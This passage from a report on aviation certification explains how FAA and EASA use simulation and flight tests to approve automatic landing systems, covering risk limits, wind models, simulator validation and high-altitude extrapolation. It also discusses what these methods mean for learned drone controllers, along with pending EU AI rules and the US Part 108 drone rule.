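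The FAA does not expect the Hummingbird's reliability demonstration to include analysis. By contrast, manufacturers seeking approval for automatic landing systems, which land aeroplanes in very poor visibility, estimate the risks in simulation because the acceptable risks are so small. They use real landings to check the simulator.

The older US guidance, AC 120-28D, is no longer current. On 20 May 2026, the FAA issued its replacement, AC 20-191, or the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*. It is voluntary guidance on one way to meet the underlying regulations. The European equivalent is in CS-AWO, the certification specifications for all-weather operations published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022) states the requirement and gives these acceptable risks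 per landing:

| Outcome | All variables vary as expected | One variable held at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 60 m past the start of the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 (beyond 823 m) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 914 m) |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centreline of a 45 m runway | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
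| Wing tip, engine or propeller touches the ground before the wheels | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The variables include weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, wind, turbulence and errors in the landing guidance. When wind is the variable held at its worst value, the acceptable risk depends on how often pilots receive reports of such winds.

The second column prevents a good average from hiding a dangerous condition. Suppose the centre of gravity is at its rearmost limit in one landing in a hundred. Those landings could have a risk of one in 10,000 without pushing the overall average above one in a million. But the manufacturer would have to show a risk ten times lower with the centre of gravity held at that limit.

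These limits don't apply to delivery drones, but the imaginary drone would have exceeded both kinds. It crashed on one flight in 20,000 overall, and with the heaviest parcel always on board, it would crash on one in 2,000. The test would detect this three-factor failure even though it fixes only one factor at a time, because the other factors still vary together at their natural rates. The simulation would need enough runs to include the rare combinations.

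The FAA uses the same average limits. For landings guided by satellite signals with corrections from a ground station, it also limits the risk from navigation errors that nobody detects:

$$P_{UL|E}(E) \times P_{md}(E) < 10^{-5}$$

$P_{UL|E}$ is the probability of an unsuccessful landing given an error of size $E$, and $P_{md}$ is the probability that the monitoring system misses that error. For example, the monitor may miss a 2-metre error in the measured distance to a satellite at most 0.06 percent of the time, and up to 1.6 percent of landings with such an error may then be unsuccessful. The controller has to cope with the false readings that the monitor is most likely to miss, but not with every false reading.

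### The wind in the landing simulator

Both authorities publish wind models for these simulations, and the FAA also accepts others that it has approved. In its wind model B, the mean wind speed $u$ at a height of $z$ metres is

$$u = U\,(0.43\log_{10} z + 0.57)$$

where $U$ is the mean wind speed at 10 metres. A wind of 8 metres per second at that height becomes 11.4 at 100 metres, close to the 11.1 that the power law gave earlier. Horizontal gusts follow a bell curve, with a turbulence intensity of 15 percent and a length scale of 183 metres. The FAA (1971) used the same two values more than fifty years ago.

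The distribution of mean winds comes from about 2,000 reports by UK airlines flying around the world. These reports are enough to describe ordinary landings, but too few to estimate how often very rare winds occur, such as those met once in 10,000 landings. The guidance therefore also calls for tests in known cases of severe wind shear that fall outside this distribution.

A drone manufacturer couldn't use this landing model unchanged, because its gusts would be gentler and slower than those a drone would meet near the ground. An aeroplane landing at 70 metres per second crosses 183 metres of air in under 3 seconds, but the same air would take 23 seconds to pass a drone hovering in an 8-metre-per-second wind. In Huang's computed airflow, gusts near the drone stayed correlated for only about 3.6 seconds.

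If a manufacturer trains a learned controller in wind model B and also runs the approval simulations in that model, the results can't show whether the controller has overfitted to it. The European landing provision doesn't require manufacturers to hold back any conditions for the final test or limit how often they may run the simulation beforehand.

### Real landings as a check on the simulator

European applicants have typically made about 100 real landings to show that the simulator predicts what the aeroplane does. If it does, the manufacturer can rely on the simulator for the rare cases. The landings alone are too few to show that the failure rate is acceptable, because even 100 without a failure would leave an upper bound of about 3 percent, or 30,000 times the permitted average.

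The FAA's guidance lists the parts of the simulation that need review, including the aerodynamic data, ground effect, the wind models and how disturbances enter the equations. The manufacturer can demonstrate accuracy by comparing simulated and recorded landings moment by moment. This check is much stricter than comparing average errors, which hid the oscillations of Wada and colleagues' friction-trained controller.

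Flight tests should reach the strongest steady wind for which the manufacturer seeks approval, typically at least 25 knots from ahead, 15 from the side and 10 from behind. Because testers cannot control the wind, both authorities accept a fallback of at least four landings in winds of at least 80 percent of the limit. EASA accepts this only if the landings show satisfactory margins and match the simulation, the aeroplane's loading is close to the critical case, and simulated landings at the full wind limit still have margin left.

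The fallback would be less reassuring for a hovering drone. If drag grows with the square of wind speed, a test at 80 percent of the wind limit produces only 64 percent of the drag at that limit.

### From a low runway to a high one

Aviation authorities let manufacturers use simulation to extend flight test results to higher airports, within limits. A manufacturer that makes 10 to 15 landings at 5,000 feet can get approval for runways up to 8,000 feet if the validated simulation also succeeds at that elevation. Landings at 9,000 feet support approval up to 10,000 feet. From 11,000 feet upwards, simulation doesn't count, and the flight tests have to take place at the full elevation.

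If the density altitude on the test day is lower than the airport's elevation, the flight test counts only for the lower altitude, so cold weather can't be used to make the test easier. For example, a landing at a 5,000-foot airport in air as dense as standard air at 4,000 feet counts as a 4,000-foot test.

The simulations should cover temperatures up to 40 °C above standard and pressures up to 50 hectopascals below standard. At 8,000 feet, the hottest, lowest-pressure case has an air density of about 0.78 kg/m³, or a density altitude of around 14,500 feet. That air is about a quarter thinner than standard air at 5,000 feet, where the flight test took place. EASA and the FAA also call for a sensitivity analysis, which varies the conditions near each limit to check that performance does not suddenly become unsafe.

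This method could work with a fixed learned policy. The simulator can run the same network that will fly, so only the model of the aircraft and the air has to extrapolate beyond the flight data. But if the manufacturer also trained the policy in that simulator, the policy may have adapted to the simulator's errors, as the X8's controller did. Good agreement between simulation and flight at 5,000 feet would then be weaker evidence of what happens at 8,000 feet.

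### Proposed rules for machine learning

The European Union is developing aviation rules specifically for AI, which do not bind manufacturers while they remain proposals. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains draft specifications for AI trustworthiness, along with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Unmanned Airspace describes it as the first of two steps, with a second proposal planned for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

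EASA wrote the draft in response to the section of the EU's AI Act on high-risk systems. That section requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It also requires developers to test against measures and thresholds defined in advance, a safeguard that a published flight-test plan also provides. Systems that keep learning in service must limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The Act does not apply these requirements directly to aircraft, so aviation rules have to impose them on manufacturers.

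The idea of representative data needs some adaptation for reinforcement learning. An engineer who trains a network to recognise runways can compare the training photographs with the runways and weather the network will encounter. A policy trained in simulation generates its own data by flying in the simulator, so evidence about the data has to include evidence about the simulator.

The proposal's first uses may also differ from flight control. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the proposal is meant to prepare for AI-based assistance and for teams of people and AI. Those uses include systems that advise a pilot, whereas a learned control law moves the rotors or control surfaces itself.

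EASA has also been revising its concept paper on AI, a separate guidance document, and invited comments on the proposed third issue until 12 August 2026.

The industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aviation products that use machine learning. Following it would be voluntary unless an authority accepted it as a means of compliance. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance describes the agency's planned work and does not require any tests. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn.

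Presumably, RAPTOR would belong in the first group because its weights are fixed, and the controller that learned to fly the Citation II would belong in the second. An approval for a system that keeps learning would have to cover the learning method and the limits on what it can learn, as well as the flights testers observed.

### The unfinished US drone rule

In the United States, many drone companies are waiting for Part 108, a rule on routine flights beyond the operator's sight that the FAA published as a proposal on 7 August 2025. According to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, it would let qualified operators make such flights without seeking a waiver for each case.

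The final Part 108 rule is not yet in force. The FAA sent it to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that its contents were not yet public. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December 2026 as the legal deadline for publication.

The rule will affect manufacturers as well as operators. Under the public proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets FAA-accepted standards instead of obtaining a type certificate like the one Wing applied for. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a Transportation Department official who expected the final rule to stay close to the proposal. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) advises manufacturers to start preparing their design, production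 and documentation processes.

Much of the testing required for a learned controller could then depend on the standards the FAA accepts, including how strong a wind to test in and whether to repeat the tests after retraining. Those requirements will remain unsettled until the FAA publishes the final rule and accepts standards under it.
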